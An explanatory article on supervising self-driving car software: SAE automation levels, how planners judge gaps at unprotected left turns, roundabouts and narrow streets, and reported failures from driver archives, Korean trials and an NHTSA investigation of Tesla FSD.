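# Why drivers must still take over from self-driving software: turns, narrow roads and close traffic

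## What the software does and what is left to the driver

Self-driving software steers a car, controls its speed and follows a route. It uses cameras and, in many cars, radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In most cars sold with such software, a person must still sit at the wheel, watch the road and correct the car when it makes a mistake.

The driver sets a destination and switches the software on. At the first junction, the car must turn left across oncoming traffic. It stops, waits for a gap and goes. The driver also has to judge each gap, check the pedestrian crossing at the far end of the turn, and keep a foot near the brake in case the car sets off into a gap that is too short. If the car keeps missing good gaps and a queue builds up behind it, the driver presses the accelerator or makes the turn by hand. A few streets on, parked cars on both sides leave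 room for only one vehicle. The driver looks past them for oncoming traffic, watches for opening doors, and stops the car if it carries on into a stretch where two cars cannot pass. On the main road, a van cuts in just ahead. The driver checks that the car is already slowing and brakes at once if it isn't.

### Who watches and who acts

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines the commonly used levels of driving automation in its standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Most of what the public calls self-driving is at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

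At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout and stays responsible. SAE calls this partial driving automation, though carmakers and regulators mostly call it driver assistance. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The driver must also "steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety", according to a handout by the public-education campaign PAVE (2026). The car may give no warning before it errs, so the driver has to spot the error.

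In Level 3, or conditional automation, the software drives within set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals. These operating conditions, known in the industry as the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues describe how narrow they can be under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping. The rule restricts such systems to roads like motorways, which have controlled access and a physical barrier between the two directions. Road works, tunnels, merges and poor weather fall outside the conditions, and each triggers a signal to take over. Such a system would not have switched on during the trip across town.

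Besides answering that signal, a Level 3 driver must respond to failures in the vehicle itself (a burst tyre would be one), according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. If the driver doesn't respond to the signal, the car must still stop safely, as the Czech car site Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* points out. This is one reason Level 3 cars need expensive backup systems.

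At Level 4, driverless operation, the software drives within its operating conditions and brings the car to a safe state if something fails. Anyone on board is a passenger and doesn't have to take over, even if the car has a steering wheel and prompts them to use it. Some operators have remote staff who can send guidance to a car that gets stuck.

### A level is not a mark for skill

SAE International defines each level of driving automation by how the manufacturer intends the person and the software to divide the driving duties, regardless of what either does in practice. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even though they are neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on some roads and Level 3 on others.

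Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the clearest example. It changes lanes, obeys traffic lights, turns at junctions and drives through roundabouts on city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. *Article 39*, Tesla's dossier for European regulators, explains that the level reflects how the design is meant to divide responsibility between the driver and the software, and would stay the same however capable the software became. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.2% of Tesla's tests at intersections, failing about one in 125. Tesla, which compiled the figures to win approval, counts none of the failures as safety-critical, but at Level 2 the driver is responsible for catching all of them.

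According to Auto.cz, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. It could not turn left at a junction, but within those limits its driver could read messages, which FSD drivers may not do.

People do not always behave as the automation level assumes, and they can be more cautious than it requires. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train examiners, at a dummy wheel in the back of a car while a hidden professional drove it through real traffic jams, imitating a Level 3 system. The assessors knew they were free to look away, but most of the time they kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to act, much as Level 2 requires. This is weak evidence about a commuter who has used such a system daily for a year, because the study observed only eight professionals on a single outing, and their job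 is to notice what other drivers do.

### How the car chooses a path

The work falls into three steps, which the computer repeats many times a second.

1. **Perceive.** From the sensor data the software estimates where the lane edges are, what colour the lights show, and the position, type and speed of everything nearby.
2. **Predict.** For each road user it estimates several possible next moves with a probability for each. The oncoming car will probably go straight on, and there is a small chance that it will turn.
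3. **Plan.** It compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds, weighing the risk of collision, traffic law, comfort and progress. It picks the best one, and the car carries out the first fraction of a second of it before the cycle starts again.

An error in an early stage of the software can cause errors in later stages. Suppose the perception software places an oncoming car 10 metres farther away than it is. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, the software overestimates the gap by about 0.7 seconds, and the planner may select a turn it should have rejected.

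In a modular system, engineers build these steps as separate programs. Some of the programs may be neural networks (software that learns from examples), but they pass each other information that engineers can read, such as a list of objects or a set of forecasts. Engineers can also write rules into the planner, such as a minimum gap for a left turn. When the car makes a mistake, they can check whether it missed an oncoming car, misjudged its speed or applied a bad rule. The weakness of this design is that engineers have to foresee the situations the car will meet. For example, a rule never to cross a solid line is usually sound, but the car may need to break it to get past a lorry unloading in its lane.

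An end-to-end system replaces most of that chain with one large network that turns camera images into a path. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving until its path comes close to what good drivers did in the same scene. FSD works this way. Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate safe human driving, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) dates the change to version 12 of the software. Such a network can pick up habits that nobody would think to write down, like edging forward to signal an intention to go. But there may be no line of code that sets the minimum gap, so engineers have to change the training to change the behaviour. Tesla has told European regulators that such software does not fit rules written for deterministic systems, and has asked for exemptions from some of those rules.

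Software trained to imitate good drivers has few examples of recovering from a bad position to learn from, because good drivers seldom get into one. If the car drifts half a metre too close to a row of parked cars, it is in a situation its training barely covered, and its next output may make matters worse. Developers can add simulated or staged recoveries to the training. Many systems also combine a trained network, which proposes a path, with separate checks that can reject it.

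### Two faults that pull against each other

Software is overcautious when it waits, slows or stops where a competent driver would safely proceed, like the car at the left turn that lets six usable gaps go by. Software is brittle when it works well in most cases but fails abruptly when a scene differs slightly from them. In an invented example, a car that has passed thousands of parked vehicles without trouble meets a flatbed truck with steel beams sticking out behind. The software mistakes the tail lights for the end of the truck and steers toward the beams. Odd shapes are a recognised difficulty. When Bazilinskyy and colleagues chose situations that would challenge a real system, they included unusually shaped vehicles, motorcycles, road works and erratic drivers.

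Overcaution and brittleness call for different responses from the driver. The driver usually has time to think when the car is overcautious, but a brittle car may drive perfectly for a month and then fail with only a second or two for the driver to react.

Making the software wait less at a left turn can also make the turn less safe, as some invented figures show. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. Its estimate of when the next car will arrive is usually good, but is occasionally 3 seconds too long. If the software requires an estimated gap of at least 8 seconds, the car still has at least 5 seconds when the estimate is wrong, which is enough. But it will pass up every 6-second gap, and on a busy road it may wait for minutes. If engineers lower the requirement to 5.5 seconds, the car will take the 6-second gaps and hold up the traffic behind it less. But a bad estimate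 could then leave only 2.5 seconds for a 4-second turn.

Making the car more cautious also causes problems. After a crash into an odd-shaped load, engineers might make the car brake for anything it cannot identify, and it will then brake for steam and plastic bags. An end-to-end system has no single threshold to adjust, but training it on more patient or bolder drivers has a similar effect. Better perception and prediction can reduce both needless braking and failures to brake. Changing the threshold mostly reduces one by increasing the other, so a driver whose car has become more decisive after an update has reason to watch it more closely for a while.

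### The terms for a handover

A takeover is the transfer of control from the software to the driver. The car can start one with a takeover request, which is a signal for the driver to take control. SAE calls this a request to intervene, and SAE International's *automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, says that the person should then "promptly begin or resume" driving. If the driver takes control without being asked, the takeover is driver-initiated. Level 3 depends on the takeover request, while at Level 2 the driver must be ready to act without one.

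A disengagement is the logged moment when the software stops controlling the car. It can come after the takeover has begun. For example, a driver may see a van pushing in, grip the wheel and start to turn it half a second before the software disengages. In Simmons Wavelength's table, a Level 2 system disengages as soon as the driver wants it to, while a Level 3 system that has issued a takeover request keeps driving for a suitable time before disengaging.

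Intervention is the broadest of these terms and covers any human act that corrects or replaces what the software was doing. A driver who presses the accelerator at the left turn while the software stays engaged has intervened, but a count of disengagements would not include that intervention.

For the van, the usual measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the van is 12 metres ahead and travelling 4 metres a second slower than the car:

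TTC = 12 m ÷ 4 m/s = 3 s

The calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. It also misses a short gap that isn't closing. If the van matches the car's speed, there is no TTC to calculate, even though at 50 km/h a vehicle covers those 12 metres in less than a second.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 3 availability has shrunk in Europe and the United States. BMW offered its system from 2024 to mid-2026. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed there to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company then left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS. S&P Global blames high cost, weak demand and slow regulation, and adds that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards.

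China is moving slowly towards Level 3. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives their speed limits as 80 km/h on designated fast roads in Beijing and 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. Neither was available to private buyers as of February 2026, according to AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reported that by October officials were working on a second batch of approvals. BYD is still testing and has talked of commercial use in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

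Level 4 is available to the public mainly in taxis. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless service had spread to 14 US cities by September. California recorded about 1.53 million driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day by Hubbard's calculation in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities and has begun taking private orders for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to the trade site Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026).

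With few exceptions, the systems private buyers can use on city streets are Level 2. Mercedes-Benz has focused on a supervised system that handles turns, junctions and traffic lights, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, and Ford, GM and Rivian are extending hands-free assistance to more models. Tesla lists FSD as available in North America, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. In Europe, the company renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in October after the German transport ministry called the old name misleading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland*. On 20 November, Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it, while Germany, France and Spain had not yet done so. Under the Italian terms, described in unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026), the software may drive through city junctions and change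 lanes, but the driver must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road and be ready to step in.

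## Turning across traffic, at junctions and through roundabouts

A left turn across oncoming traffic is unprotected when no green arrow holds the oncoming cars back. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) divides driving into 21 behaviours and gives this turn the highest safety load. The car must keep clear of oncoming vehicles, avoid people on the crossings and stay stable through the curve, while obeying the signal and the rules of priority. Where people drive on the left, as in Australia, the right turn poses the same problem.

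The car has to choose a lane, stop, creep forward until it can see, judge a gap, commit to it and clear the junction. The software can go wrong at each step, with different signs of trouble at each one.

### Choosing a lane and stopping

Well before the junction, the software has to work out which lanes allow the turn. It compares its route with signs and painted arrows, which may be worn or hidden under queueing cars. It also has to estimate how long a lane change will take in the surrounding traffic. If it gets this wrong, the screen can show a left turn while the car is still two lanes away, with no indicator on and the turning lane filling up.

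Six of the first 64 entries in *First-hand Reports*, a Queensland driver's archive of trips with FSD in a Tesla Model Y, describe the car choosing a lane too late or choosing the wrong one. Two of the six are similar and may describe the same event. The driver picks what to record, so the entries show what can go wrong but not how often. In one, the car was due to turn left but moved into a right-turn-only lane. In another, it turned onto a main road and went straight to the rightmost lane, although it had to turn left again shortly afterwards. Once it changed lanes so late that the driver stepped in to avoid missing the turn. The driver calls the habit "lane selection procrastination" and says it persists even when the indicator is already on. The driver also reports one success, described as rare, in which the car anticipated a right turn while merging and quickly took the proper lane.

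A car in the wrong lane can always carry on and find another route, but it becomes dangerous if it forces its way across or turns from a lane meant for going straight. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system reports mostly smooth performance* (2025) describes a ride in Seoul in which FSD entered a left-turn-only lane by mistake when its route went straight on. It waited for an opening and moved back into the middle lane. A more attentive driver wouldn't have been in that lane, but the reporter counted the recovery among the most impressive moments of the ride.

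To stop correctly at a junction, the software must find the stop line, identify the signal for its lane and read it. The driver's best clue is whether the car is slowing. At 50 km/h and 40 m from the line, a car has to brake at about 2.4 m/s² to stop in time, which anyone on board will feel. At 20 m it has to brake hard, at 4.8 m/s², so a driver who waits that long to see whether the car will slow has very little room left to brake.

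The Queensland car once missed a stop line, and the driver braked to avoid another vehicle. In another entry, FSD may have just run a red light. When a left-turn light went green, the car briefly signalled right and did not move until the driver nudged the accelerator. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver assistance, either FSD or the older Autopilot, was on.

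### Creeping forward to see

At many junctions, the car's sensors don't have a clear view from the stop line. A parked van hides the traffic on the main road, or a vehicle waiting to turn the other way hides the lane behind it. The car has to edge forward until the view is clear.

Some invented measurements show why this is awkward. A car is leaving a side road, and the corner of a parked van is 5 m to the left of its camera. Traffic from the left runs 1.5 m beyond the van's outer side. If the camera is x metres short of that side, the software can see this far along the lane:

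visible distance = 5 m × (x + 1.5) ÷ x

With the camera 3 m short, it sees 7.5 m of road. It sees 12.5 m at 1 m and 35 m at 0.25 m, and has to come within about 10 cm to see 80 m. Most of the view opens up in the last half-metre, and if the camera sits behind the windscreen, the front bumper is well out in the lane by then.

The software therefore has to estimate what it cannot see as well as what it can. It cannot safely assume that a hidden stretch of road is empty, but it may never go if it always assumes that a fast car is about to appear. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that, wherever views are blocked, guarding against every possible hidden road user may be infeasible or may make the car far too conservative. They propose a probabilistic safety check instead. A human driver does roughly the same at a blind corner, but somebody still has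 to choose how much risk is acceptable.

Software that is too cautious jerks the car forward repeatedly without completing the turn, while software that isn't cautious enough moves it smoothly past the point where the driver could first see traffic. The driver may also see something that a particular camera doesn't. In Queensland, one self-driving car suddenly slowed and drifted a little because of a car that had stopped on a side road to the left. The driver later found the stopped car in footage from the left pillar camera but not the front camera, and suspected tree shadows.

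### Judging the gap

To judge a gap, the software needs the distance and speed of the next oncoming vehicle and the time its own turn will take. Suppose the car is waiting at the edge of the oncoming lane and must travel 12 m before its rear bumper is clear. From rest, accelerating at 2 m/s²:

t = √(2 × 12 m ÷ 2 m/s²) ≈ 3.5 s

The car needs a gap of about 6 s, including 0.5 s for the delay in starting and a safety margin of 2 s. Traffic at 50 km/h covers about 83 m in that time, so the car needs that much clear road.

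That distance is right only if the assumed speed of the oncoming car is right. At 65 km/h, the car covers 83 m in 4.6 s, which cuts the margin from 2 s to about 0.6 s. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* gives a significantly larger minimum gap when visibility is poor.

How long the car waits for a 6-second gap depends on the traffic. If oncoming vehicles are randomly spaced and arrive at an average rate of q per second, the share of gaps longer than T seconds is e^(−qT). On average, the car lets e^(qT) − 1 gaps go by before a usable one comes. Multiplying that number by the average length of the gaps it refuses gives the mean wait:

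W = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) ÷ q

For 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every 3 seconds on average, the results are:

| Gap required | Clear road at 50 km/h | Share of gaps long enough | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 69 m | 19% | 8 s |
| 6 s | 83 m | 14% | 13 s |
| 7.5 s | 104 m | 8% | 26 s |
| 9 s | 125 m | 5% | 48 s |

Adding 1.5 seconds to the margin doubles the wait from 13 to 26 seconds. An engineer who adds a small buffer, either for extra safety or because the software's distance estimates are slightly uncertain, can make an ordinary wait long enough that drivers behind sound their horns.

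Real traffic isn't randomly spaced, because cars in a single lane keep at least a second or so apart and traffic lights up the road release them in bunches. If long breaks come regularly between the bunches, a slightly larger margin may add very little to the car's wait. If the car's own green light is short, the light may change before any gap appears. The formula also keeps the required gap fixed, while a person who has waited for a minute may accept a shorter one. The doubling is most realistic on a steadily busy road with no signals nearby.

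The driver can't see the software's estimate of a gap, only the car's first movement. In the Queensland archive, FSD once started a right turn slightly early and briefly seemed to come close to an oncoming vehicle going straight, but the turn ended safely.

A car that waits a long time to turn can still pull out into an unsafe gap. Loveday (2021), in *Anxiety-Inducing Drone Footage Of Tesla FSD Beta Unprotected Lefts*, described an early version of FSD as overly cautious and at times "outright scary" on repeated attempts at an unprotected left turn. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) found something similar when it tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 91 versions of an unprotected left turn, three times each. The software collided in 7 of the 273 runs (2.6%) and failed the test. Of the 266 runs without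 a collision, 92% were rated ultra-conservative on a measure based on time to collision.

All seven collisions happened in runs that began with a time to collision of 0.40 to 1.11 seconds, far less than a turn takes, so it isn't clear how many a competent driver would have avoided. The number of runs classed as "ultra-conservative" also depends on the measure. Judged by the distance the car kept, only 29 of the 266 runs were ultra-conservative and 87 were normal. Still, after a dozen of the slow turns, a passenger would have had little reason to expect a crash.

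### Committing and clearing the junction

Stopping with the front of the car in the oncoming lane is usually worse than either waiting at the line or completing the turn. In the earlier example of a 6-second gap, suppose the car starts after 0.5 s, accelerates for 2 s and has covered 4 m when the software aborts the turn. Braking at 4 m/s², the car stops a second later, 6 m into the turn and across the oncoming lane. By then 3.5 s have passed and the next oncoming car is 2.5 s away. The stopped car needs about 3 s to finish the turn, including another half-second to get going.

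If the turning car had kept going, it would have cleared the oncoming lane with 2 s to spare. Whether there is a collision now depends on the oncoming driver, who is about 35 m away. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts within a second and brakes hard needs about 28 m to stop, but one who is looking at a phone will hit the car.

Software can hesitate like this because it makes a new plan many times a second. If its estimate of the gap hovers around the minimum it will accept, one plan may be to go and the next to stop. Engineers can require stronger evidence to abandon a turn than to decide against starting it, but the car must still be able to stop if a child runs onto the crossing.

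When the software hesitates during a turn, the driver may feel the acceleration fade or see the steering wheel twitch back. Braking hard then can leave the car stopped in the path of oncoming traffic. The safest time to overrule a turn is before the car enters the oncoming lane. After that, if the exit is clear, accelerating may be safer than braking.

In a low-speed example from the Queensland archive, a car began to pull out in a car park with shoppers nearby and another car waiting. It stopped halfway and unexpectedly shifted into reverse, and the driver took over. Nobody was in danger, but the same behaviour in front of traffic moving at 50 km/h would be dangerous.

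Before the car starts a turn, the software has to predict whether there will be room in the road it is entering and whether the pedestrian crossing will be clear. If it checks only the oncoming lane, the car may stop for a pedestrian while its rear is still in the path of traffic. The car also has to follow the right curve. One of the archive's most serious turning entries describes a right turn that cut well into the lane of oncoming traffic, and the driver also had to step in at turns onto a small bridge. On another day, the car waited at a green light to avoid blocking the intersection.

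### When it is unclear who goes first

Although a gap calculation assumes the oncoming car will hold its speed, its driver is also watching the turning car and often changes speed in response. Drivers encounter these changes at junctions without signals, when two cars face each other and both want to turn, and whenever someone slows down for no obvious reason.

*DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on data for training driving models, includes a question about the last case, on whether an oncoming vehicle that slows has agreed to give way to a car turning left. The paper's answer is no. The oncoming vehicle may be slowing for its own turn or for a queue, and it could speed up again. Software that treats slowing as permission will sometimes turn in front of a driver who didn't intend to give way, but software that ignores slowing altogether will keep waiting even when a driver flashes the headlights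 to let it go.

Some researchers model the encounter as a game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier work by Rahmati and colleagues in which the turning driver can turn or wait and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. Two of the four combinations work well, because one driver goes and the other gives way. If both go, they may crash. If both give way, they lose time and face the same choice again. When they choose at the same moment, neither can be sure which of them the other expects to go first. In another version of the model, one driver moves first and the other responds, which removes much of the doubt.

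Drivers often edge forward and watch how the other car responds. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) presents a planner that does the same. Before committing, it makes small probing movements and infers from the oncoming car's response whether that car will yield. In simulated left turns across dense traffic, one existing planner ended in deadlock and another waited unnecessarily for the approaching car to pass. In 20 runs, the new planner had no collisions and one deadlock.

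Twenty runs are too few to show that the method is safe. Even if the true collision rate were 10%, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no collisions. The simulated drivers also react as their designers expect, but a real driver might take a probing movement as a mistake and brake hard, or as a challenge and speed up.

FSD has handled this kind of courtesy both well and badly in Queensland. In heavy traffic it stopped to let another car turn right, although no road marking required it. At a busy intersection it gave way to a truck and so missed the green light, though the driver was still impressed. But when another driver stopped in a car park to let it go first, it faltered partway through the manoeuvre and the driver had to take over.

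### Roundabouts

At a roundabout, the car gives way to traffic from one direction and joins it. A shorter gap is enough because the car doesn't have to cross a whole lane in front of fast vehicles. With the same 1,200 vehicles an hour and a required gap of 4 s, the waiting formula gives a mean wait of about 4 s, compared with 13 s for the left turn.

The harder part of a roundabout is often working out where everyone is going. The software has to choose a lane that suits its exit, predict which circulating cars will leave before they reach it, and signal its own exit at the right time. An early error may leave the car in the inside lane when it needs to exit. If it then cuts across, the driver has to avoid a vehicle alongside that was probably in the blind spot a moment earlier.

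The Queensland archive's roundabout entries are mostly favourable. The driver tested FSD on an exceptionally complex roundabout, and it went through smoothly. It also handled a busy roundabout and made a U-turn at another highly complex one. On the approach to that U-turn, the screen twice briefly showed the wrong lane change. If the outside indicators also flash, such an error can mislead people waiting to enter, who use the indicators to guess whether a car is about to leave.

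### The trial in South Korea

The Korea Expressway Corporation, a government-affiliated body that runs the national expressways, tried FSD version 14 on public roads on 15 December 2025. It published its report on Naver Cafe, a Korean forum service, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wows South Korea in Highway Driving Test* (2026). Four people, including the head of the corporation's mobility department, rode in the car from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and used all four driving modes, from the very cautious "Sloth" to "Mad Max".

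*Tesla FSD earns high praise in South Korea’s real-world autonomous driving test*, by Alvarez, describes a test on three motorways and on city streets in Dongtan, Sejong and Daejeon, among other places. The testers judged that FSD already drove better than an ordinary person in the cities, with very few exceptions, and named unprotected left turns and intersections in work zones as exceptions. They called its motorway driving excellent, although it often broke bus-lane rules and speed limits.

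The exception deserves some weight because the testers were otherwise so enthusiastic. But they tested the car for only one day, split between motorways and several cities. Alvarez doesn't say how many left turns the car attempted or got wrong, and the comparison with ordinary drivers seems to have been the testers' impression. Segye Ilbo's *테슬라 FSD 국내 6000대… 정부 차원 안전성 시험은 ‘전무’* reported in October 2026 that the transport ministry had run no road-safety tests of FSD, although 5,898 cars in the country were using it. The ministry says the cars come in under a trade agreement with the United States, based on the maker's certification that they meet American standards.

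A later private Korean test showed a related failure in FSD v14 Lite, a version for older Tesla hardware. The testing group Motline released a long video of the software in July 2026. According to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Fails to Detect Oncoming Traffic During Nighttime U-Turn* (2026), the car was about to leave a U-turn lane at night when another vehicle approached fast from behind. The software didn't respond effectively, and the driver intervened.

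### The US investigation of traffic violations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment and that it released an FSD update the same week.

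The table shows crash reports that companies must file under a standing federal order. NHTSA sorts these reports by what the car did.

| What the car allegedly did | Crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
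| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one of these failures, so the rows can't be added up. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the six, the car had apparently stopped completely and then driven into the junction against the light. A driver who sees the car stop has good reason to think it has recognised the signal, and may relax just before it drives off. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

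Complaints are allegations, and people rarely report successful turns to a regulator. The counts don't give a failure rate without the number of miles or junctions driven. But they do show that the faults in the Queensland archive, such as choosing the wrong lane or turning into opposing traffic, are not limited to one car or one country's roads.

NHTSA is also examining whether drivers can supervise the software in these cases, including whether they had a warning or enough time to respond. Some reports describe the car moving into an opposing lane with little notice or chance to intervene. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter from NHTSA dated 3 December 2025, asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the software's reading of the signals,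 its planned path, any alerts and the driver's inputs. It also requested the miles driven with FSD engaged, which would make it possible to calculate a rate per mile. By then the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62.

In late 2026 the investigation still appeared to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists the investigation's opening, but no upgrade, recall or closure. NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in reduced visibility, to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

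## Passing on narrow roads and meeting oncoming vehicles

On a street with cars parked along both kerbs, traffic in both directions uses the same strip of road. The software has to measure the free width and decide whether two vehicles fit side by side. If they don't, it has to work out which vehicle should wait, find a place to pull in, and pass slowly once the way is clear. If both vehicles are already in the narrow stretch, one has to reverse.

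### Whether two cars fit

Suppose two cars, each 2.1 m wide with its mirrors, meet where parked vehicles leave 4.8 m of free road. The cars take up 4.2 m between them. That leaves 0.6 m for three gaps, one on the outside of each car and one between the two, so each gap is 0.2 m if the drivers share the space evenly. A driver may well creep through. A planner that requires 0.3 m per gap will stop, because it needs:

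2 × 2.1 m + 3 × 0.3 m = 5.1 m

Measurement errors make this worse. The software has to estimate the inner edge of the parked cars on each side of the road and both sides of the oncoming car. If each of these four positions can be 5 cm out, the errors add up to 20 cm at worst. A planner that allows for the worst case will stop unless it measures 5.3 m, even though its rule requires only 5.1 m. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error is closer to 10 cm (√4 × 5 cm). The planner could then accept 5.2 m and be wrong only occasionally.

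An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the software measures 5.1 m where there are only 4.8 m, it drives in expecting gaps of 0.3 m and gets 0.2 m. Nothing touches as long as both cars stay perfectly straight, but a car at an angle needs more room. For a rectangle of width w and length L, turned by an angle θ:

occupied width = w cos θ + L sin θ

A car 4.7 m long and 2.1 m wide, turned by 3 degrees, takes up about 2.34 m of the road's width. The extra 0.24 m is more than one whole gap. Cars steering around parked vehicles are at a slight angle much of the time, so when two meet, one often has to stop and straighten up while the other creeps past.

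Low speed gives the best protection. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 2.4 m to stop from 10 km/h and 13 m from 30 km/h. Two cars approaching each other at 30 km/h therefore need 26 m between them to stop without colliding. If the car keeps going at 30 km/h towards a gap that looks tight, the supervising driver should brake well before the oncoming car is that close.

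If the software stops at a gap the driver thinks is passable, steering through by hand is safer than pressing the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed but leaves the steering to software that may have just misjudged the width.

### Who waits, and where

When an obstacle blocks only one side of the road, there is often a rule for who goes first. German traffic law, for example, requires a driver passing an obstacle on their own side to let oncoming vehicles through first. No such rule applies when cars are parked on both sides. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers on single-track roads should pull into a passing place on their left or wait opposite one on their right, give way to vehicles coming uphill when they can, and reverse to a passing place if necessary. Two drivers who meet on a level street still have to agree on who goes first.

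The software should ideally decide whether to go or wait before it enters the narrow stretch, but it rarely has a clear view far enough ahead. A car passing a 60 m row of parked vehicles at 15 km/h takes about 14 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 30 km/h covers 120 m. To be sure of getting through first, the software would need a clear view of 180 m, the length of the row plus the 120 m beyond it, and few old streets are straight for that long.

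A car entering a narrow road usually needs a space to retreat to, such as a driveway or an empty stretch of kerb. The space must be long enough to steer into, and a 5 m gap is too short for a 4.7 m car to enter forwards. The software must also distinguish parked cars from cars waiting in traffic. In one entry of *First-hand Reports*, the Queensland archive, FSD hesitated in traffic and began to pull in behind a parked car. The driver corrected it quickly, and another driver honked.

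Reversing is the last resort, and it is harder if other cars have followed. LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am* (2026) describes one of Waymo's test cars turning into a narrow dead-end street in May and mounting the kerb as it tried to reverse the street's whole length. Residents said the same thing had happened twice more by the Wednesday night. Waymo's London cars had safety drivers on board while they mapped the city, and it is unclear whether the person or the software was driving. The repeated visits suggest a routing problem, since a driver who knew the street would not have gone in.

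### Why two careful cars can both stop

Software can fail to get through even when it measures everything correctly. Two self-driving cars approach each other on a street wide enough for one. Each predicts that the other will continue down the middle at its current speed, calculates that every path forward would end in a collision, and stops. Each then predicts that the stationary car ahead will stay there, so it still has no way forward.

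Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, which studied how a robot could move through a crowd of pedestrians. Once the crowd was dense enough, the planner classified every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stopped or made needless detours. Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each pedestrian's movement more precisely would shrink the areas to avoid but would not be enough. Even a perfect forecast of each person taken separately can leave no free path, because people get through crowds by making room for one another.

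Their model forecasts all the paths together. For two cars, a simplified version is:

P(both paths) ∝ P(path A) × P(path B) × closeness factor

The closeness factor is near 1 when the two cars' paths stay well apart and falls towards 0 when the paths bring the cars close together at the same moment. This removes the combinations in which the cars collide and leaves those in which one car pulls in and the other goes, so the planner can choose a way forward.

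When two self-driving cars meet on a narrow street, they still have to determine which goes first, as two drivers do at a left turn. If they run identical software and are in nearly symmetrical positions, they may both keep waiting or both keep moving forward.

Two cars that have stopped for each other can break the deadlock by choosing at random whether to go. Suppose that every 4 seconds each car sets off with probability p, and backs down if the other one moves as well. The deadlock ends when exactly one car goes, which happens on a given attempt with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.1, that probability is 18%, and the cars need an average of 5.6 attempts, or about 22 seconds. If p is 0.5, they need an average of only two attempts, or 8 seconds, but both cars set off at once in 25% of attempts, compared with 1% when p is 0.1. Accepting a shorter gap at a left turn involves a similar tradeoff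 between waiting time and awkward moments.

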